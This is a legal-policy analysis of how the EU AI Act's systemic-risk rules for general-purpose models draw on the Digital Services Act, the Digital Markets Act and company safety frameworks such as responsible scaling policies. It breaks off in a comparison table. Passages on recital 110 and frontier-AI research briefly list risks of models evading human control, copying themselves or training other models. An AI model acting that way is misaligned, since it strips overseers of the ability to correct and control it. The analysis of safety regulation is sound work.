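# Company safety frameworks and the Digital Services Act as sources of the EU's rules for the most capable AI models

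## The EU rules, the company policies and the claim that connects them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its articles cover finished AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models that developers build such systems on, and puts extra duties on the companies with the most capable models. A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how those companies can meet these duties.

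On one account, the EU's rules for the most capable AI models have two sources. Their legal structure comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and their practical content comes from safety policies that AI developers had been writing for themselves since 2023. If the content came from the companies, the EU is to some degree holding them to rules of their own making. A legal structure taken from a law about social networks and search engines may also fit AI models badly.

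### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. Since "a wide range" is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb that a model generally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. However, a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it meets both conditions, because transcription is a narrow task.

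Some of these models have what the Act calls systemic risk, and are called systemic-risk models for short. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure in the rule of thumb. The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

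High-impact capabilities are defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or of learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. It may argue that its model should be an exception to the classification, but the Commission has ruled out in advance the argument that the company's safeguards have already dealt with the danger. On the Commission's reading, a model with good safeguards still poses the risks that they address, although the company can count the safeguards towards its duties.

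It is not clear how many companies this covers. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, reported that the Code's drafters had 5 to 15 providers in mind, while about 33 models met the threshold at the time. Prović treats the gap as a flaw in the threshold, and it may be one, but the first figure is for companies and the second is for models, and a single company can have several models.

### The four duties of Article 55(1)

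Article 55(1), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full, requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to do four things:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to bring out harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from the development of the model, its release or its use;
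- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
- secure the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it against attack.

The second duty is broad because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk broadly. Such a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale along the chain of firms that build on the model, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55(1) does not specify how much risk is too much, what a company should test for first, or when it should hold a model back. Someone had to supply these details, which is why the company policies are relevant.

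### What the Code is, and what signing it achieves

The Act leaves the detail to codes of practice until European standards bodies produce harmonised standards, the technical standards they write at the Commission's request. Those standards take years to produce, while the Code took eleven months. According to Prović, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on successive versions.

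It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the Safety and Security chapter is specific to systemic-risk models, and "the Code" refers to that chapter below, unless stated otherwise. A signatory company promises to write a Safety and Security Framework (the "EU Framework") describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. For each model, it must follow this framework to identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. It then reports the result to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. Every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

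Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the Safety and Security chapter only. Meta had not signed by July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A company that doesn't sign has the same four duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

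The chapter itself, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states in its opening objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have judged the Code adequate for showing compliance, and the Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to it. It may also count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. The Code gives companies a simpler way to show compliance, but only a harmonised standard brings a legal presumption that they have met their obligations.

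Since 2 August 2026, a company that loses that case can face penalties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives this as the date when the AI Office could begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

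### The Digital Services Act

The DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, places its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and search engines. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the Union, or a tenth of its population (European Board for Digital Services, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations*, 2026). Article 34 requires these companies to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Services Act*, 2022). They must do so every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also mitigate the risks under Article 35, undergo audits under Article 37 and publish reports under Article 42(4) (LSE Law, 2023). Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first risk assessments and audit reports in late 2024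 (Knight-Georgetown Institute, *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*, 2025).

The DSA Observatory's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* counts this duty among the law's regulatory firsts. If that is right, anyone drafting a systemic-risk duty for AI models in 2023 had one obvious precedent in EU law and few others. But the two laws mean different things by "systemic risk". Karathanasis, in *The Regulatory Interplay Between the AI Act and the DSA*, points out that the AI Act ties it to a model's intrinsic capabilities and how its effects spread along the value chain, while the DSA deals with platform-level risks.

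### Company safety frameworks

A company safety framework is a developer's own policy on which model capabilities would be dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. The level of ability that triggers a response is called a capability threshold. For instance, a company might decide that once a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without stronger safeguards, or will stop developing it until those safeguards exist. Other common names for such a framework are "frontier AI safety policy" and, as in the title of *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), "frontier safety policy".

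No EU law required these documents when the first companies wrote them. They were well established before the Code, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024) already advises developers to spell out the arguments implicit in their model cards and safety frameworks. (A model card, or in its longer form a system card, is the document on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model.) In 2024 a group of AI companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to Prović, they agreed to set up a risk-management framework. From then on the idea belonged partly to governments too, which makes it harder to credit the companies alone.

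### The two-source claim

Stated precisely, the claim has two halves, and they concern different texts.

The first half of the claim is that lawmakers took the structure of the Act's systemic-risk rules from the DSA. In that structure, a numerical threshold singles out a few very large actors, which must assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their own products under the Commission's supervision. The second half is that the drafters of the Code took its working content from company safety frameworks: a written policy, danger levels that the company fixes in advance, tests of whether a model has reached them, safeguards matched to each level, and a rule for when not to proceed.

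Either half of the claim could be true without the other, and each has some support in the literature. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* finds common features in the DSA and the AI Act that set their systemic-risk duties apart from other risk-based EU law. For the second half, Prović writes that the framework the Code requires "mirrors" the policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had already drawn up, and adds specificity to them. The remark carries some weight because Prović is a policy officer at the AI Office, though writing in a personal capacity. But both sources describe similarities, which don't show that the EU's rules came from the DSA or the company policies. Two texts can be alike because one drafter borrowed from the other, because both borrowed from somewhere else, or because the problem leaves few sensible ways to write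 a rule.

The order of events is the easiest part to establish.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2022 | The EU adopts the DSA | European Parliament and Council |
| From 2023 | AI developers write company safety frameworks, an established practice by October 2024 | *Safety cases for frontier AI* |
| 2024 | AI companies sign the Seoul commitments | *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* |
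| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | European Commission |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code | European Commission |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Chapter V begin to apply to new models; older models have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | European Commission |

The table leaves out the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act because it did not yet include the rules on general-purpose models. The proposal came before the EU adopted the DSA, so listing its date could seem to disprove the first half of the claim. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes a proposal that sorted AI by levels of risk, with bans on some uses at the top. According to CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models as a parallel regime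 during the negotiations, when large models such as the one behind ChatGPT appeared. The political agreement of 8 December 2023 included these rules.

### Three tests of descent, and two rivals

The following tests are this reference's own.

1. The supposed source came first. Both sources pass on the dates above. So would a great many other texts, which is why the test can only rule candidates out.
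2. The two texts share distinctive features that other candidates lack. A duty to "assess risks" proves next to nothing, since half of modern regulation contains one. An unusual combination of elements, or an odd choice of words, is worth far more.
3. Documents show a route from one to the other. A draft that cites its model would do, or a negotiator's account of where a clause came from. This is the strongest evidence, and the hardest to find.

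The third test has at least a plausible starting point in the Code. Its list of compulsory risks states that the drafters took "international approaches" into account, as the Act told them to. The Code also requires each EU Framework to be state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. Where the leading developers set the state of the art, this requirement allows their practice to shape the EU rules, but these provisions don't yet show that it has done so.

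Two rival sources need to be tested in the same way. One is product-safety law, the EU rules on placing goods on the market, from toys to medical devices. Its vocabulary appears throughout the texts. Companies "place" a model "on the market", carry out "post-market monitoring" and may face a recall, and harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. Little of this vocabulary resembles the DSA's, and a fair account of the AI Act's legal structure has to explain why it is there.

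The other rival source is the general risk-management standards that organisations of every kind use. The Code divides risk assessment into identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, which is very close to the sequence in ISO 31000, the best-known of these standards. Its glossary defines systemic risk management as "coordinated processes and measures to direct an organisation with regard to systemic risk", and ISO 31000 defines risk management in almost the same words. The order of the steps is therefore weak evidence for the second half of the claim. The evidence has to come from features that would not be expected in a general standard, such as danger levels that a company defines by what its models can do.

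## What the AI Act took from the Digital Services Act

### From no duties to two tiers, 2021 to 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave the makers of general-purpose models no duties of their own. One recital asked suppliers of "pre-trained models", along with sellers of software and network services, to cooperate with the company that built the finished AI system. According to Kutterer, the proposal followed the pattern of EU product-safety law and treated the builder of the system as the manufacturer. The Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers, and expected the builder to get the information it needed from the supplier.

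The Council, which represents the member states, changed its approach several times. In November 2021, under the Slovenian presidency, its draft explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. The French presidency then added a separate title for it. The Czech presidency extended some of the duties on high-risk systems to it but left the details to a later act, which avoided a clash between governments. Kutterer points out that a company could still escape the rules by banning high-risk uses in its terms of use. The Council agreed on this position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

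The Parliament was slower, so it had time to respond to ChatGPT. Its position of 14 June 2023 covered every foundation model, the usual term at the time for what the Act now calls a general-purpose model. The company behind such a model would have had to identify, reduce and mitigate foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document any risks it could not remove. The Parliament proposed these duties months before the negotiators turned to tiers. It had passed the DSA only a year earlier and may have had it in mind, but its text did not single out the most capable models.

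In October 2023 the Commission and the Spanish presidency, which negotiated for the Council, proposed dividing the models into tiers, with the heaviest duties for the most capable. France, Germany and Italy responded with a plan for self-regulation through codes of conduct, which would have relied mainly on companies' own commitments.

The political agreement of 8 December 2023 kept the tiers. Every provider has to document its model and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models have further duties, because their models may carry "systemic risk", a category that the agreement added to the Act. The agreement also gave codes of practice a smaller role, as one way to show compliance with duties that the Commission can enforce.

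### What observers saw at the time

Kutterer published her analysis five weeks after the deal, working from a leaked compromise proposal of 7 December because no final text was public. She says the agreement combined the substance of the Parliament's position with the structure of the Council's, and added elements of the DSA and its sister law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). She writes that Chapter V "now follows the approach taken in the DSA for online platforms", with general duties for all providers and heavier ones for those with very large platforms or very capable models.

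She also suggests that negotiators might have drawn on the DSA because they were short of time, faced a fierce public argument about existential risk, and found the problem familiar, since the guardrails that keep a chatbot from giving harmful answers resemble the content moderation that platforms already do. Some scholars had gone further and argued that the DSA itself was the right law for foundation models. Kutterer was less sure that it fit, because the DSA covers intermediaries that carry other people's content and have fairly little control over it, whereas a developer chooses what to train its model on.

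This is useful but indirect evidence that the AI Act drew on the DSA. Kutterer infers the DSA's influence from the shape of the agreement, and says only that the similarity to platform risks "likely played a role". The Commission's proposal, which guided the deal, was not public when she wrote, and she does not quote a negotiator who credits the DSA. The wording of the laws is better evidence, and some of it suggests a different source.

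### The right to contest, which came from the Digital Markets Act

The DMA is the EU's 2022 law on "gatekeepers", the companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission proposed it together with the DSA in December 2020. Kutterer noticed that the AI Act follows the DMA rather than the DSA in letting the developer of an AI model argue its case to the Commission. A platform that disputes its status under the DSA has to go to court, as Zalando and Amazon did. Under the DMA, a company can argue its case to the Commission first. Apple did this for iMessage and Microsoft for Bing, Edge and its advertising service, and the Commission opened four market investigations to examine their arguments. Kutterer thinks the AI Act may have followed the DMA because so little was known about the systemic risks of these AI models.

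The resemblance goes further than she describes. In the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a company may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally, although it meets" the condition, its model poses no systemic risk. Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) uses the same words for a company that wants to avoid gatekeeper status. Both laws also require companies to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within" a fixed period, which is two weeks in the AI Act and two months in the DMA.

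Under the AI Act, the Commission can consider a model's reach when deciding whether to designate a model that has not met the main test. It presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The DMA also uses 10,000 business users as one of its thresholds for gatekeepers, but the DSA has no such figure.

Article 52 is almost certainly modelled on the Digital Markets Act (DMA). This is the clearest case of borrowing in Chapter V, and the first half of the two-source claim needs correcting to reflect it. The procedure by which a company enters the regime, or argues that it should not be covered, comes from the DMA. The DSA's influence must therefore lie in what happens once a company is covered.

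### The two laws article by article

The table compares the DSA's extra duties for very large platforms and search engines with the AI Act's rules for systemic-risk models. It also includes the DSA's provisions on supervision and fines, so that each part of the AI Act's regime can be compared with a DSA provision.

| Feature | DSA | AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the extra duties | Art. 33: services with 45 million monthly users in the EU | Art. 51: models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Changed: the threshold measures training compute instead of users |
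| How a company enters the group | Art. 33: the Commission designates the service | Art. 52: the company notifies the Commission, which can also designate a model | Changed, on the DMA's pattern |
| Contesting the classification | In court | Art. 52: first before the Commission | Changed, on the DMA's pattern |
| Assessing systemic risks | Art. 34: every year, and before launching critical features | Art. 55(1)(b): no fixed interval | Carried over without the timetable |
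| Mitigating systemic risks | Art. 35: with a list of possible measures | Art. 55(1)(b): no list | Carried over without the list |
| Crisis response | Art. 36: the Commission can require platforms to act in a public security or health crisis | No equivalent | Left out |
| Independent audit | Art. 37: at least once a year, at the company's expense | No equivalent; under Art. 92 the Commission may evaluate a model | Left out |
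| Access to data | Art. 40: for regulators and vetted researchers | Art. 91: for the Commission | Carried over for the regulator, left out for researchers |
| Compliance officers | Art. 41: an independent compliance function | No equivalent | Left out |
| Published risk reports | Art. 42: assessments, mitigation measures and audits | No equivalent; under Art. 52(6) the Commission publishes a list of models | Left out |
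| Codes | Art. 45: codes of conduct | Art. 56: codes of practice | Carried over, with a stronger legal role |
| Supervisor | Art. 56(2): the Commission alone | Art. 88: the Commission alone | Carried over |
| Complaints and alerts | Art. 53: complaints from users | Art. 89: complaints from firms that build on a model; Art. 90: alerts from a scientific panel | Changed |
| Corrective measures | Art. 71: the Commission can make a company's commitments binding | Art. 93: the same, plus restriction, withdrawal or recall | Carried over, with product-law remedies added |
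| Maximum fine | Art. 74: 6% of worldwide turnover | Art. 101: 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | Changed |
| Model evaluation, incident reports and security | No equivalent | Art. 55(1)(a), (c) and (d) | New |

The AI Act is most closely linked to the DSA by its definition of systemic risk. Article 34 of the DSA refers to "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public security and public health, among other things. The AI Act's definition, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on a similar list of interests.

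The shared term "systemic risk" would, on its own, be much weaker evidence that the AI Act drew on the DSA. Andrea Palumbo's *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* traces the term to a 2010 regulation that set up a European board to watch over the financial system. In finance, it means that one failure can bring down others, and it has nothing to do with elections or fundamental rights. The DSA was the first EU law to apply the term to interests such as these, and the AI Act does the same in much the same words.

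The AI Act's choice of supervisor also closely matches the DSA's. Article 88, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" Chapter V. The DSA uses the same phrase for its rules on very large platforms. Under product-safety law, national market surveillance authorities normally supervise and enforce the rules, but for general-purpose models they can only ask the Commission for help.

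The AI Act's rules on codes take their procedure from the DSA, but their legal effect is closer to that of the rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The AI Act and the DSA both tell the authorities to "encourage and facilitate" the drafting of codes at Union level, and to aim for codes with clear objectives and key performance indicators that take account of "the needs and interests of all interested parties". The shared wording is too long and too specific to be chance. But the codes serve different purposes, as Kutterer explains. A code under the DSA is a tool for mitigating risks, while a company can use a code under the AI Act or the GDPR to demonstrate compliance.

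### What the negotiators left out

The main parts of the Digital Services Act that the AI Act left out are the annual audit, researchers' access to data and the published reports. All three let someone other than the company and its regulator see how the company handles risk. Without them, the Commission has to do most of the checking.

The European Commission can get some help from independent experts and from firms that build on a model. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft implementing rules on how the Commission would choose experts and involve them when it evaluates a model under Article 92. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) set out in July 2026 how firms that build on a model can complain about its provider. But unlike a DSA audit, which takes place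 every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem, an Article 92 evaluation takes place only if the Commission decides to carry one out.

Researchers and the public get much less. In January 2024, Kutterer called rules on access to advanced models for risk evaluation "noticeably lacking", and the final Act did not add any for outside researchers. Article 55 does not require companies to publish their risk assessments either. The article, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, applies the Act's confidentiality rules to whatever a company hands over, including trade secrets. The Code's publication rules for the Model Report later restored a little openness.

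It is unclear why the negotiators dropped these parts. Two reasons are plausible, though both are guesses. Three large member states resisted binding rules, and some of the material is sensitive, since a detailed report on how a model helps with weapons could itself do harm. The negotiators adopted the DSA's central duty and its supervisor but left out most of the provisions that let outsiders check how well a company has carried out that duty.

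### What product-safety law explains

Article 55(1)(b) of the *EU AI Act* draws on both the DSA and product-safety law. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Its structure is very similar to that of the corresponding sentence in the DSA, which concerns risks from the design, functioning or use of a service. The phrase "the placing on the market" comes from product-safety law, where it refers to the moment when a manufacturer first supplies a product and becomes responsible for it.

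The concept of placing a product on the market suits physical goods better than language models. A developer can use a model inside the company for months before selling access to it, so the Act has to settle when the model counts as placed on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that, under recital 97, a model counts if its developer builds it into its own system and that system goes on the market or into service. Models used purely for internal processes are exempt if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so a developer that uses such a model only internally may still have to follow the rules. The DSA does not need a similar provision, because a platform with 45 million monthly users is already in use.

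Several other features have the same origin:

- Harmonised standards, with the presumption of conformity that they bring, are product law's usual way of turning broad requirements into technical detail.
- The duty to report serious incidents has no counterpart among the DSA's systemic-risk duties. The makers of medical devices have a duty of the same name, and so do the providers of high-risk AI systems elsewhere in the AI Act.
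- Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are the standard remedies for an unsafe product. The article belongs to a chapter called "Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance".

The lack of pre-sale checks in Chapter V suggests that the DSA was more than a minor influence, even though the list of features from product-safety law is long. Under product law, a manufacturer has to show that its product meets set requirements before selling it, and for riskier products an independent body often has to check. The AI Act applies that method to high-risk systems, with conformity assessments and certificates, but Chapter V does not use it. A company can release a systemic-risk model without a certificate or anyone's approval. It has to manage the risks itself, continuously,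 under the Commission's supervision, as a platform does under the DSA.

The product-law vocabulary probably came from the rest of the AI Act. The negotiators added Chapter V late to a statute that already had its definitions, standards bodies and market surveillance chapter, and they used what was there. If they had put the same duties into an amendment to the DSA, as some scholars wanted, much of this vocabulary would have been unnecessary. But the 2021 proposal had nothing like the risk-assessment duty or the central supervisor for models, so the negotiators had to bring those in from elsewhere.

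The drafters of the AI Act could have taken some features from either the DSA or other EU laws. For example, under Article 93, as published on ai-act-law.eu, a provider may offer commitments to reduce a risk during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding. The DSA has a similar rule in Article 71, but so does the DMA, and the Commission has had this power in competition cases since 2003.

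### Palumbo's argument that the two laws share one approach

Palumbo goes further than Kutterer, arguing that systemic-risk management in the DSA and the AI Act is a single regulatory approach, different in kind from earlier risk-based EU laws. Both laws address harm to the systems that a society depends on, as well as to individuals. Both leave the company to work out what such harm consists of and what to do about it, while the Commission supervises and can steer the result.

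Palumbo finds the second feature new and troubling. Many EU laws make companies assess risks to fundamental rights, but fundamental rights are established legal concepts. Public security and "society as a whole" are much vaguer, and people disagree about them for political reasons. A company that decides how far to protect them, and who loses out as a result, is making choices that a legislature would normally make. Palumbo calls this power "quasi-regulatory" and asks whether EU law allows lawmakers to give it to companies. He points to the *Meroni* judgment of the 1950s, in which the EU's Court of Justice began to set limits on delegating powers to private bodies.

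He concedes that the DSA's list of systemic risks is open-ended, while the AI Act's definition reads as a closed list. He doesn't think this matters much in practice, because almost anything could count as a negative effect on society as a whole. The DSA covers risks "in the Union" and the AI Act covers risks with an impact "on the Union market", but he discounts this difference too, since both laws rest on the EU's power to regulate the internal market. The difference he calls significant is the source of the risk. A platform poses systemic risks because so many people use it, whereas a model with few customers can pose them because of its capabilities.

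This last difference seems larger than Palumbo suggests. He argues that the harms can be similar even if they spread differently, which is probably right for disinformation. But a platform can study harms on its own service as they happen, while the developer of a new model has to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon before anyone tries to use it that way. The DSA provides no method for doing this, and a model could fall below all of the DSA's thresholds for reach and still be dangerous.

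Palumbo also draws less of his evidence from the AI Act than from the DSA. He says the power to restrict other people's rights is "most evident in the DSA", and his main example is a platform that removes lawful disinformation. He cites preparatory documents as a sign that lawmakers wanted the two regimes to work together, but the AI Act document among them is the 2021 proposal, which predates the Act's rules on systemic-risk models. Recital 118, on platforms that contain such models, is better evidence. Palumbo makes a good case for studying the two regimes together, but he doesn't try to explain how they came to be alike.

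### What came from research on frontier AI

The AI Act has a threshold in floating-point operations and a duty to test a model by trying to make it misbehave. These could not have come from the DSA, but they were familiar by 2023 to researchers who worked on "frontier AI", their term for the most capable and possibly dangerous models.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered how a law might define such models. Academics, think-tank researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft wrote the paper together, although not every author endorsed every claim. They wrote that one "simple approach" would be to cover any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". They estimated that a training run of this size would cost about $100 million or more in compute alone. A regulator could apply such a threshold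 before training began, and anyone who could afford to cross it could probably afford to comply.

The paper offers the figure as an illustration and says that it is not a definite recommendation. It also acknowledges that a fixed threshold would become less effective as algorithms improve. The same amount of compute would produce a more capable model each year, so increasingly dangerous models could fall below the threshold. The paper suggests that the threshold could fall over time according to a formula. The EU addressed the problem by letting the Commission amend the threshold.

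Kutterer quotes this passage and writes that the Act adopted the "simple" approach. She credits the idea of regulating models by compute to the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Anderljung worked. She reports that compute entered the negotiations late and that the figures under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26. The negotiators settled on 10^25, a tenth of the figure in the paper, and her account does not explain why. The number could also have come from a US executive order of October 2023, which used 10^26 as a threshold for reporting to the government. The figure in the Act therefore looks like the result of bargaining, although the method has a fairly clear origin in research.

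The Act's test for high-impact capabilities, that they "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, may have come the same way. Anderljung and colleagues quote an earlier paper that described frontier models as "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models". Their own main definition depended instead on whether a model could have dangerous capabilities. They saw the drawback that a regulator would have to judge the danger before knowing whether the law applied. Some of them preferred to define the frontier by capability alone, and the EU did much the same. A model falls under Chapter V because it is advanced, and its developer then has to find out how dangerous it is.

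Kutterer found it unclear whether "high impact capabilities" are the same as dangerous ones. She also called the definitions tautological, since the Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities and defines those capabilities by what the leading models can do. A recital quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu is meant to address this by calling for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Training compute may be a good predictor of general ability but a weaker predictor of danger.

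The duties in Article 55 only partly overlap with the paper's proposals. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities, protect their models with state-of-the-art security and keep monitoring them after release. The Act has a version of each. They also wanted outside experts to examine the models, and standard protocols that would tie the decision to release a model to its assessed risk. Article 55 doesn't require outside experts, and the Act has no counterpart to the DSA's audit. Article 55 also has no protocol for release decisions, which company safety frameworks were meant to provide.

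### Recital 110

Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation, but they do not create duties. Recital 110 contains the Act's most detailed explanation of systemic risk, and it reads like two lists joined together. Kutterer summarised it from the political agreement. The first part covers major accidents, disruption of important sectors, effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Apart from the accidents and disruptions, most of this would fit in the DSA, whose own list begins with the dissemination of illegal content.

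The recital then lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, including lower barriers to developing weapons, stronger cyberattack capabilities, interference with physical systems, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The DSA was not written with these risks in mind. Three of the four dangerous capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues gave as examples appear in the recital in some form: help for non-experts with biological or chemical weapons, offensive cyber operations, and evasion of human control. Their fourth example, personalised disinformation, is closer to the risks that the DSA covers.

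The wording of this part closely follows the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, which the G7 governments published in October 2023, during the EU negotiations, so the paper is probably not the direct source. Kutterer names the same document as an example of the international approaches that the codes of practice were to consider. The G7 list has much in common with voluntary commitments that seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had made at the White House that July. The companies had agreed to test whether their models could help with weapons, had cyberattack capabilities or could copy themselves. Some of what they had promised to test for thus reached the AI Act through the G7 document before drafting of the Code began. The Code's own lists of risks later drew on recital 110.

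## How company safety frameworks worked before the Code

By August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a rule for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Article 55 of the Act contains no such rule. The companies' policies share a basic design, much of which came from METR, a small non-profit.

METR, which was still called ARC Evals in 2023, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) sets out its version of a company safety framework, which it called a responsible scaling policy, where "scaling" means making models more capable.

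### How the mechanism works

A company first names a capability that could cause great harm. One of METR's examples is a model that can guide a would-be terrorist through the biology needed to make a weapon. Few people have that expertise now, but a model could make it widely available.

The company then sets a threshold, because some help is harmless. Any model trained on textbooks can repeat what is in them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all compared a model's help with what people could already do by other means, such as a search engine.

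Next, the company tests its models at regular intervals to see whether they are close to the threshold. It measures the intervals mainly in "effective compute", which treats a better training method as extra computing power. If a new method gets the same results from half the compute, switching to it counts as doubling effective compute.

The tests need a margin for error because a model can improve a lot between one test and the next. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model that narrowly avoids triggering them would then be at no more than about two thirds of the dangerous level by the next test, which leaves room for training to continue while staff run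 the tests. The calculation assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly with compute, which Anthropic acknowledged may not hold in the middle of training.

Each threshold comes with safeguards. For the weapons example, METR says the company must make sure that nobody, including its own staff, can get the model to help with a weapon. The company must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could remove any restrictions built into the model. If the company cannot prevent misuse, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If its security is too weak, it protects the weights as well as it can and develops no further models with that ability until its security improves.

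Someone also has to decide whether the company has met these conditions. METR wanted each policy to explain how the company would make sure staff carried it out, how outsiders could check that they had, and what would stop the company from changing the policy hastily or in secret.

### Why the authors preferred conditional rules

*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of that policy's third version, calls these promises "conditional, or if-then, commitments". An alternative was a fixed rule, such as a moratorium on more capable models or one list of safeguards for every model.

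METR's first argument against fixed rules was political. Some people thought AI could be extremely dangerous and wanted a moratorium, while others thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could accept a rule that stops development when tests find a dangerous ability and otherwise lets it continue. As METR said, this compromise depends on accurate tests. A company would continue development if the tests missed a danger, and people would soon ignore tests that constantly raised false alarms.

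Anthropic defined only its current danger level and the next one, mainly because nobody knew what later models would be able to do. It had loosely modelled the levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, but the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas nobody had yet built the models that Anthropic's higher levels would cover. It thought that a complete set of rules written in 2023 would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". It promised instead to define each further level before training a model at the level just below it.

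A conditional rule also helps a company decide which safeguards to work on first. If it wants to keep improving its models, it must have the security or misuse controls ready by the time a model needs them.

Almost two years before the Code came out, METR, the organisation behind these policies, also hoped that company practice would eventually feed into regulation. It expected companies to try out the tests and work out the practical details, after which their methods and experienced staff would help governments write better rules. It did not think regulators should simply copy the policies, and it expected outsiders to want higher standards than companies had set for themselves. This is useful evidence for the two-source claim, but METR was describing a hope about regulation in general, so it does not show what the Code's drafters did.

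### The three original policies

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out in May 2024.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
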